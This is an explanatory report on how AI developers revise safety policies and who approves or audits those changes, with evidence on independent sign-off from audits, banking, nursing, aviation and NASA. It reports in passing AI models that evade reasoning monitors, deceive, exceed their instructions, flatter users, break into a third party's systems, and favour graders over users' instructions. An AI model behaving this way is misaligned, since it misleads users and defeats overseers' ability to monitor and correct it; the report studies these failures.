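California's SB 53 is one of two sets of rules that now require developers to account for changes to their safety policies. It has been in force since January 2026 and applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. The law, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish its safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" to the framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define that phrase, so the developer is the first to judge whether a change qualifies. The 30-day window also appears to let a company loosen a rule, launch a model under it and publish the justification afterwards.

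Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI take on somewhat stricter duties. According to Zhu, they must assess their framework at least every twelve months, keep a changelog explaining how and why it changed, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The office therefore already receives the information it would need to calculate a silent revision rate for every signatory.

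A company can give a reason for its changes without listing them. Suppose a developer weakens nine commitments and writes that it has made its safeguards "less prescriptive" because threats change quickly. That may be a good reason, but readers still don't know which nine commitments changed, so they can't check whether it applies to each one. It might justify dropping a fixed testing method but not dropping outside testers. A changelog that describes changes only by theme has the same defect. On the strict reading, the rate of silence was slightly higher in revisions published after SB 53 took effect (67 percent, against 60 percent before), but eight revisions are far too few to judge the law by.

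Zhu proposes that developers should have to list every material change along with its direction. This would take little work, as developers know what they edited, and an auditor would no longer mistake a recently weakened text for the original standard. A company could still bury the important items in a long list, or decide that an awkward change was not material, but readers could at least check the list against the two texts, provided both remain available. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy SB 53, comes with an itemised changelog for four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them, which makes the changelog harder to check.

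That document also shows how a company can limit what the law covers. According to Gallagher, it is much thinner than Anthropic's main safety policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. If it is the only framework that counts under SB 53, Anthropic did not have to give California a justification for dropping the pause from the main policy, although it published one anyway. The maximum penalty for breaching the framework that does count is $1 million per violation, a very small sum for companies of this size.

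SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Harm that a chatbot does to many users separately, over months of private conversation, falls outside that definition. OpenAI could therefore weaken its Model Spec's rule on emotional reliance without having to justify the change to California.

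## Who approves a change, and who checks

A law can make a developer justify weakening a rule, but by then someone inside the company has already approved the change. OpenAI has described, though not in much detail, how it edits its behaviour specification, the Model Spec. In March 2026 it said that anyone at the company can comment on the document or propose a change, and that "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final text. Dozens of employees have written parts of it, and many more give input, including staff from research, product, safety, policy and legal.

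Product staff therefore take part, but OpenAI does not say whether they have a vote, or whether anyone votes. Its description of the process names nobody who can veto a change and mentions no record of objections. The company reports that people can often reach real consensus once they write down the tradeoffs precisely enough to see where they disagree. Writing them down is sensible, but suppose a product manager wants to soften the rule on emotional reliance and one researcher objects. If everybody has to agree, the researcher can stop the change. If broad support is enough, the change goes through and the published text doesn't show the objection. Outsiders can't tell which rule OpenAI follows.

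The usual reasons for updating the Spec include new capabilities and products, outside feedback, problems found during development and changes in safety policy. A revision prompted by a product doesn't necessarily weaken the policy. One of OpenAI's own examples, its rules for users under 18, added safeguards.

Anthropic has published less about how it revises its constitution. The approval rules in its scaling policy apply only to that policy, and no equivalent for the constitution appears to be public.

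### How OpenAI decides on a launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a formal procedure for catastrophic risks. Staff test a new model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The group judges whether the model has reached a danger threshold or needs deeper testing. If the model has reached a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group recommends release, asks for more evidence or recommends stronger protection. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". OpenAI can therefore make an exception for a launch without changing the framework.

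The Safety Advisory Group cannot block a launch. OpenAI states that its executives can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The executives also appoint its chair and its members, who serve renewable one-year terms. This falls far short of independent sign-off, which means approval from someone whose pay, promotion and budget do not depend on the change going through. The group does make the final decision on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, and a model that is not covered gets no review under it.

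Changes to the framework follow the same procedure, in which the group recommends and the chief executive decides. An executive who finds that a rule blocks a launch can therefore use that procedure either to accept the risk or to relax the rule.

The board of directors is the main check on the chief executive and can reverse a decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But the framework doesn't require executives to tell the committee when they overrule the advisory group. NASA's senior managers could likewise ground the shuttle, but apparently never heard about the launch constraint on its O-rings.

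Under the framework, OpenAI promises better records than it describes for the Model Spec. It says it will document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. The framework does not mention recording the views of members who disagreed.

None of this would have caught the flattering GPT-4o update. The framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a model update needs review only if it might plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. In the April 2025 version, released nine days before the GPT-4o update began rolling out, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework's tracked risks and left it to the Model Spec and usage policies.

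### Anthropic's trustees and Google DeepMind's councils

Under the scaling policy that Anthropic adopted in October 2024, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw the policy and decided with the chief executive whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision and the feedback they had gathered to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members hold no shares in Anthropic, and the company gave them the power to choose a majority of its directors. The officer and the chief executive also proposed changes to the policy, which the board had to approve after consulting the Trust.

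This procedure is stronger than OpenAI's, because critical comments reach the directors automatically and the chief executive cannot relax the policy alone. But the officer is not independent. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder with a stake in its commercial success. If the company followed this procedure in February 2026, its board approved dropping the promise to pause. Board approval means that more people consider a change, but they may well agree with the executives.

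Google DeepMind's safety policy used to name three councils that could approve the plan for a model nearing a danger level: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A later version replaced their names with "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind (2025) said this version gave more detail on its risk assessments, including "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", but it does not name who decides whether a risk is acceptable.

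The table compares these bodies' powers, using the October 2024 policy for Anthropic.

| Body | Power over a launch | Power over written rules | Covers the behaviour specification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec reviewers | None described | Approve the final text | Yes |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends only | Recommends changes to the safety framework | No |
| OpenAI's board and its safety committee | Can delay or reverse | Can reverse changes to the safety framework | No stated role |
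| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Decides with the chief executive | Proposes changes to the scaling policy | No |
| Anthropic's board | Learns of the decision beforehand | Can block changes to the scaling policy | No stated role |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Learns of the decision beforehand | Advises, and can choose most directors | No stated role |
| Google DeepMind's governance function | Approves plans for models near a danger level | Not stated | No |

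### SaferAI's governance scores

Stelling and colleagues also scored how the twelve safety frameworks divide responsibility for risk. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0 percent. Only Anthropic, with 75 percent, described such a position in detail, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 got 25 percent for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve scored 0 percent on internal audit, in which staff who had no part in a decision check whether it followed the rules. They also found it unclear in most frameworks who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

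The median score across all the governance questions was 20 percent. A developer that matched the best of the twelve on every question would have scored 75 percent. That gap was wider than in any other area examined. The researchers think this may be because developers can borrow governance practices from older industries but still have to invent some methods of analysing AI risk. If so, most developers could improve their governance quickly, without waiting for new research.

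These scores cover only the published text, so a company could score 0 percent and still have an internal auditor. The low scores are therefore better evidence that outsiders can't check these companies' decisions than that nobody inside is checking them. Internal review can still fail, as it did when Meta's legal, policy and engineering departments all approved the chatbot rules on romance with children.

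### Review under launch pressure

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in an *Atlantic* essay on October 3, 2026. He argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). His central argument, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), was that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He said the failures were growing as systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

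Robinson was well placed to see how pre-launch reviews worked, and he made his criticism under his own name. But he was describing a culture, which is hard to verify, and in the quoted passages he blames the pace of launches without mentioning usage or revenue. His argument does show a limit of the quick rollbacks that helped OpenAI with ChatGPT. A company can withdraw a flattering model within a day, but it cannot undo a break-in like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face. Robinson wanted AI companies to adopt overlapping protections like those at nuclear plants and busy airports, where one person's mistake is not enough to cause a disaster, and he thought new laws alone would not achieve this.

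OpenAI has delayed releases on safety grounds, which counts against the idea that it always puts launches ahead of safety. In July 2025 it postponed an open model, one that anybody can download and run, to allow more safety tests. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) reports Altman's reason, that the company could not take the model back after releasing it. OpenAI released the model the next month.

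A larger delay began in August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. It had reached this conclusion only the night before. It slowed the release and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later it also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

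OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement, and confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the new protections, including stricter isolation, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. The overview also reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to.

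OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting the document when it paused the training run, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The four-week delay may have been enough to make Astra safe, but outsiders can't tell how far the launch schedule influenced the standard, because under the framework the chief executive decides both which safeguards are adequate and whether to launch.

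The best counter-evidence to Robinson is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. The Model Spec covers both faults. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to let problems such as deception block a launch, and it did so with Astra.

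The cancellation was still an easier test of that promise than another flattering model would be. Customers dislike software that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI's commercial interests partly supported the decision. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody has reported that GPT-6.1 had won an A/B test, as the flattering version of GPT-4o had. Robinson published his essay five days after the cancellation, so he knew, or could have known, about it.

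Employees without a formal veto can still exert pressure by leaving. As of August, OpenAI had recently lost its heads of ethics and safety systems, among others. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the pause. He expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to go public, which gave them reasons both to keep releasing models and to avoid a scandal.

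Anthropic took the opposite position that month, saying that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Outsiders can judge such a claim only if someone independent has seen the evidence behind it.

### METR at Anthropic

The evaluator METR has seen some of that evidence. It compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and found that the public text understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that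 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was arguably accurate, and Anthropic did think its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the sentence left out how close the company was to the figure it denied having reached. Only someone with access to the private report could have noticed the omission, so this is good evidence that outside review can catch a misleading account. However, METR could not stop Anthropic from publishing that account in August, and METR's correction became public only months later.

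An evaluator without a veto may still get a text changed. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and said it expected the company to revise the public version. It published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated the changes, and promised a further update if the revised report contained anything else that materially affected its opinion. These steps make it harder for Anthropic to change the report silently.

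In October 2026 Anthropic expanded METR's access, giving six METR staff access comparable to an employee's, with company equipment and office space. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautions that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

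Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting this standard. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is a consulting firm that also sells services built on Claude, so its independence is more doubtful. Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators.

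Redactions have already made it harder for outsiders to check METR's work. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but Anthropic removed confidential evidence from the published report. When a British House of Commons committee asked why, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland replied that the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers (White, 2026). Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

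These redactions have a real safety reason, since the missing details could speed up the race that METR was measuring. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to withhold details that are valuable to it. Readers have to trust METR's judgment about evidence that even a parliamentary committee cannot see.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On September 12, 2026, Altman pledged that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators with employee-level access. In November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study how AI models behave. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

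NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the access as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the pledge, but thought the four groups were credible and would do valuable work. He noted that OpenAI had presented the programme as meeting its commitments under a White House agreement, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. The pilot is a reasonable first step if it leads to fuller access later, but if it replaces the pledge, OpenAI has relaxed a commitment in about two months.

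The pilots do come closer to checking behaviour specifications than most outside reviews. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, on OpenAI's premises, of whether the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developers intended). The GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's launch checks partly because none of them tested for flattery, so a reviewer who looks for gaps in the tests could prevent a similar failure.

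Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they are looking for signs that models try to subvert efforts to align or control them, including whether training gives models an incentive to do so. In earlier joint work, the two organisations found that as reinforcement learning continued, models could increasingly put the grader's preferences ahead of users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. This could cause practice to drift from written policy.

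Apollo also negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can tell whether an evaluator found no problem or OpenAI didn't allow it to look. But neither Apollo's nor Transluce's stated aims include reviewing edits to the Model Spec or the meetings where staff weigh usage figures before a launch.

### Audit requirements

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's law. It is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. SB 315 resembles California's law, so the audits probably cover catastrophic risk but not behaviour specifications. An annual audit also comes too late to stop most launches, since developers release new models every few months.

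Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a separate document for its legal commitments. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, covers its duties in California and under the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. An auditor who checked only the legal document could miss it if OpenAI weakened those practices.

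On September 29, 2026, companies signed a voluntary White House agreement, which Anthropic describes as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, have since agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

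| Outside checker | Can it block a launch or a rule change? | Does it cover behaviour specifications? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No, it reports | Not directly; it assesses risks from the models |
| OpenAI's four assessors | No, they report | Partly, through tests for faults such as deception |
| Auditors under Illinois's SB 315 | No such power reported | Probably not |
| Auditors under the White House agreement | No such power reported | No such duty reported |

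The White House agreement's minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until then, each company and its auditor will have to work out for themselves what counts as a satisfactory approval process.

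## Does independent sign-off slow harmful drift?

An obvious way to protect a safety rule is to require approval from someone who gains nothing by weakening it. Factories, banks, hospitals, drug companies and aircraft makers have all tried some version of this. The results are mixed, partly because "independent review" can refer to very different arrangements.

### What makes a reviewer independent

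Independent sign-off means approval from someone whose pay, promotion and budget do not depend on the change going through. Such a person could still be badly informed, powerless or careless, so four parts of the arrangement matter:

- Who appoints and pays the reviewer. If the company can replace its reviewer, the reviewer has a reason to be lenient.
- What the reviewer can see. Someone who reads only a summary can miss whatever the summary leaves out.
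- Whether the reviewer can block the change, or only report on it.
- Who checks the reviewer. Without a check, a reviewer can sign without looking.

An oversight arrangement can be strong in some respects and weak in others. METR's staff at Anthropic, for example, have access to a great deal of information but cannot block a launch.

### Auditing polluters in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment in Gujarat, India, where highly polluting factories must submit an environmental audit every year. Normally each factory hires and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for a random half of 473 plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

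The existing system had many safeguards on paper. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

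In the reformed half, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

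Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in smoke. When the college staff measured the same chimneys, 59 percent of the readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance, and the reform cut these by around 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the reformed plants, so the improvement came from the new incentives rather than from better auditors.

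The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues found a likely reason in the regulator's records. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power over 70 percent of the time when the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10 percent of the time when it was less than 50 percent over. The auditors could not block anything, so their honest reports changed behaviour only where somebody with power was likely to act on them.

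The researchers tested the reforms as one package, so the experiment can't show which part had the most effect. There is some evidence on the accuracy bonus. The pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants had been falling each season, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Duflo and colleagues attribute the fall to plants cleaning up, which their final survey supports. Some of it could also have come from drift among the auditors themselves, who may have grown lenient within a single year once they noticed that inaccurate readings carried no penalty.

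### Risk officers in banks

Evidence about reviewers inside a company is also relevant, though weaker, because an AI developer's safety staff are employees. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) scored the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive whose pay was closer to the chief executive's. Banks with high scores in 2006, just before the financial crisis, had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008.

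Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) later extended the period to 1995–2010. Banks with strong risk management again had less tail risk, a measure of how badly a bank's shares do on their worst days. They also had fewer bad loans during the crisis.

These are correlations, and a cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in culture. They also allowed for the possibility that a bank's risk affects its controls. But if a new chief executive strengthened the risk department and cut risky lending at the same time, the department would still appear to have caused the cut.

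Even if the link is causal, it is stronger evidence for the value of a reviewer's rank than of separation from the company, because bank risk officers are well-paid insiders who would fail a strict test of independence. The finding is therefore mildly encouraging for internal reviewers such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who has seniority and access but also a stake in the company.

### Nurses who check each other

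Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a drug before a patient receives it. In theory this is a good independent check, because the second nurse earns nothing extra if the dose goes ahead, can see the drug and the chart, and can object.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses, and nurses did one for more than 90 percent of them. But the second nurse reached an independent answer in only 36 cases, or 1 percent. Nearly all the other checks were "primed", meaning the first nurse had already shared information that could influence the second.

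Double-checks that the hospital required were not significantly associated with fewer errors. Where checking was optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower when they did. Nurses who check voluntarily may be more careful anyway or have more time, but they may also check more thoroughly because something about the dose worries them. The study found too few independent checks to show whether those would have worked. The hospital had required a second nurse to check for decades, but that nurse mostly signed without checking independently, and each double-check took 6.4 minutes.

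Other research on double-checking is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often staff did it. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. An older comparison, described in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two checkers and 2.98 with one, but the researchers who ran it doubted that such a small difference mattered in practice. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* did link double-checks to a 30 percent lower risk of missed doses, so they may help with some kinds of mistake.

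Simulations suggest why the second person misses errors. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could still have caught 29 errors at the double-check but missed all of them. In 14 cases, they had discussed the incorrect step without noticing the problem. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and a belief that the check is unnecessary among the reasons nurses skip it. Shared responsibility is also a problem, since each checker can rely on the other.

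### Surgical checklists

Surgical checklists show what can happen when a successful safeguard becomes compulsory, although they are not independent sign-off, because the surgical team checks itself. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported on a 19-item checklist introduced at eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients, and complications from 11 to 7 percent. The trial had no control group, so other changes at those hospitals could have contributed.

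Ontario then told its hospitals to adopt checklists and publish their compliance, and the hospitals reported very high compliance. In a 2014 paper, Urbach and colleagues compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals before the change with a similar number afterwards. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, and neither difference was statistically significant.

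Surgery was already safer in Ontario than in the eight pilot hospitals, which left less room for improvement. But the pilot hospitals had also wanted to take part and had help with training, whereas a hospital ordered to use the checklist can report full compliance just by ticking the boxes. Ontario's figures would have counted a team that did this as compliant.

### Approval boards for software

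Some companies require an outside manager or a change board to approve every change to their software. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, examined this practice using research by DORA, a programme that surveys software professionals. It reported that teams with external approval released less often and took longer to release a change and to recover from failures, while their changes failed just as often as other teams' changes. The book recommended review by colleagues who know the code, backed by automated tests.

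These surveys are the best evidence that sign-off can take a lot of time and achieve nothing, but they rely on what people say about their own teams, and companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up a board. The failures they counted were also ones that show up quickly, such as an outage or a change that has to be undone. An update that made users slightly more dependent on a chatbot would count as a success. When a rule protects people from slow harms, some delay in changing it could even be useful, because it gives critics time to object before staff get used to the change.

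### Certifying drug advertisements

British drug companies must have their advertising certified before they use it. The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), which the industry's trade association set up, enforces the rule. Until 2016, PMCPA's *Clause 14* required two people to certify each item, including a doctor or pharmacist (or a dentist, for dental products). Both signed on behalf of the company, which chose them and usually employed them. They could still block an advertisement, because the company was not allowed to issue it without their certificate.

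In *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*, Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015) counted 597 British cases from 2004 to 2012 in which drug companies broke their industry's code of practice, more than one a week. Misleading claims were the most common offence. The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority treated 100 of the cases as especially serious, and in a quarter of those the company had broken a promise it made after an earlier ruling.

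Zetterqvist and colleagues did not test certification itself. Nobody knows how many bad advertisements the signatories stopped, or how many of the 597 cases involved material they had approved. The figures show only that others still found many violations despite compulsory sign-off by the company's own signatories.

The British and Swedish systems for regulating drug advertising are more informative about who checks the reviewer. Swedish drug companies had to send copies of their printed advertisements to an industry-appointed examiner, whose routine monitoring started 430 cases, 47 percent of all Swedish complaints. Britain's industry regulator, the PMCPA, was also supposed to monitor advertising, but its monitoring led to only two cases in nine years. Penalties were tiny in both countries, averaging about 0.005 percent of drug sales in Britain and 0.014 percent in Sweden. Such small penalties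 may explain why Sweden's more active examiner still found about one breach a week.

Limited access to evidence also restricted what reviewers found. Vilhelmsson, Davis and Mulinari (2016), in *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation*, examined 74 British rulings against companies that had promoted drugs for unapproved uses. Rival companies had made 57 percent of the complaints, and nearly all the rulings concerned printed material that any doctor could read. In the United States, whistleblowers and prosecutors with access to internal documents described hidden campaigns for some of the same drugs. Johnson & Johnson paid £2,500 in Britain over one advertisement implying that the antipsychotic Risperdal suited young people. It paid $2.2 billion to settle a much broader American case, in which prosecutors alleged that it had planned to increase the drug's sales for children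 and had paid doctors to prescribe it.

The certification rule has itself loosened. According to the trade publication PMLive, pharmacists could certify some material under a doctor's direction from 2006 and all material from 2014. In 2016 the code cut the number of signatures from two to one, as PMCPA's *Guidance about certification* confirms. The stated aim was to match the European industry's code, according to PMLive's *From two final medical signatories to one*, though PMLive later described the change as a way to speed up compliance. The trade association, the ABPI, has since proposed letting non-medical staff certify more categories.

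Each step is defensible, since pharmacists know a lot about drugs and the current rule, PMCPA's *Clause 8*, bars people from certifying material they developed. But together the steps resemble the drift that sign-off is meant to prevent. A company that wants faster approvals doesn't have to weaken its safety rules if it can gradually weaken the approval process. Breach counts can't show whether the looser process caused harm, because they depend mostly on who complains.

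### Boeing's own certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, lets some Boeing engineers certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers, and they reported to it. Under a scheme Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to Boeing managers.

In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor triggered software that pushed the nose down. A 2020 report by the House transportation committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the certifying staff who responded perceived potential undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that some certifying staff knew about, but did not tell the FAA about, a 2012 simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to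 the software and called the result catastrophic.

The survey doesn't prove that pressure kept the certifiers quiet. They may have thought a trained pilot would react faster, as Boeing assumed in its safety analysis. But although they had good access and real authority, they failed where the regulator relied on them, and they were paid by a company in a hurry to compete with Airbus.

In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in choosing the Boeing employees who certify the company's aircraft, and prohibited Boeing from interfering with their work. Boeing also reorganised their unit. In February 2024 an expert panel found that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide who gets furloughed.

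### NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, because foam from its fuel tank had punctured a wing during launch. Foam had hit earlier shuttles too, and NASA had come to accept the strikes, much as it had accepted O-ring damage before Challenger. The accident board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. Under that arrangement, the 1983 O-ring waiver would have needed its approval.

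NASA set up the authority under its chief engineer, who delegated decisions to named experts. In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, it moved most of this power to the engineering departments of its field centres. Programme managers still could not waive technical requirements alone. Engineers at the centres work closer to the hardware, so they may notice more than a small group answering to headquarters. But the programmes also give their centres work, and the board had wanted to keep technical decisions separate from programme interests.

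An early test came in June 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both formally opposed the next shuttle launch because foam could still break off. Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle landed safely. Neither official could stop the launch, but Griffin knew their objections and had to explain why he disagreed, whereas senior managers had not heard the engineers' objections before the Challenger launch.

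The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing a crew, but that is very little evidence that the new system worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the program's first 113 flights. At that rate, it would still have had about a two in three chance of completing 22 more flights safely.

### Which outcomes the studies measured

Studies of independent sign-off have looked at different outcomes, so success in one study doesn't offset failure in another. For example, a reviewer can make reports more honest without preventing harm, or prevent harm but cause long delays.

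| Arrangement | Honest reporting | Harm | Delay | Drift over years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's reformed audits | False reports of compliance fell by about 80% | Pollution fell, mostly at the worst plants | Not measured | Study lasted two years |
| Strong risk officers in banks | Not measured | Lower risk of large losses, but only a correlation | Not measured | Long period, but no measure of whether rules loosened |
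| Required double-checks by nurses | Not measured | No significant reduction in errors | 6.4 minutes per check | Not measured |
| External approval of software | Not measured | Failures equally common | Slower releases | Not measured |
| Certification of drug advertising | Not measured | Many breaches, but no comparison without certification | Not measured | Breaches counted for nine years, with unclear trends |

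The last column, which matters most for policy erosion, is nearly empty. None of these studies compared organisations with and without independent sign-off to see whose rules or habits slipped further. The study of decay in drug plants comes closest, since it found that FDA inspections halted the decline, but inspections happen after the fact and are not approvals. The claim that sign-off slows drift is therefore mostly an inference from studies of honesty and harm and from a few accident investigations.

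### Conditions for useful sign-off

Across these cases, reviewers seem to do better when the company under review can't replace them or cut their pay. The reformed auditors in Gujarat had this protection, unlike the old ones and Boeing's certifiers. Reviewers also need someone to repeat a sample of their work. Gujarat and Sweden arranged this, but the nurses and the British signatories usually worked without it.

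Timing also matters, because a reviewer who hears the proposed answer first will usually agree with it, as the primed double-checks suggest. Someone with the power to act on a bad report must also be likely to do so. That person needn't be the reviewer. Gujarat's auditors could only report, but the regulator who read their reports could shut a plant down.

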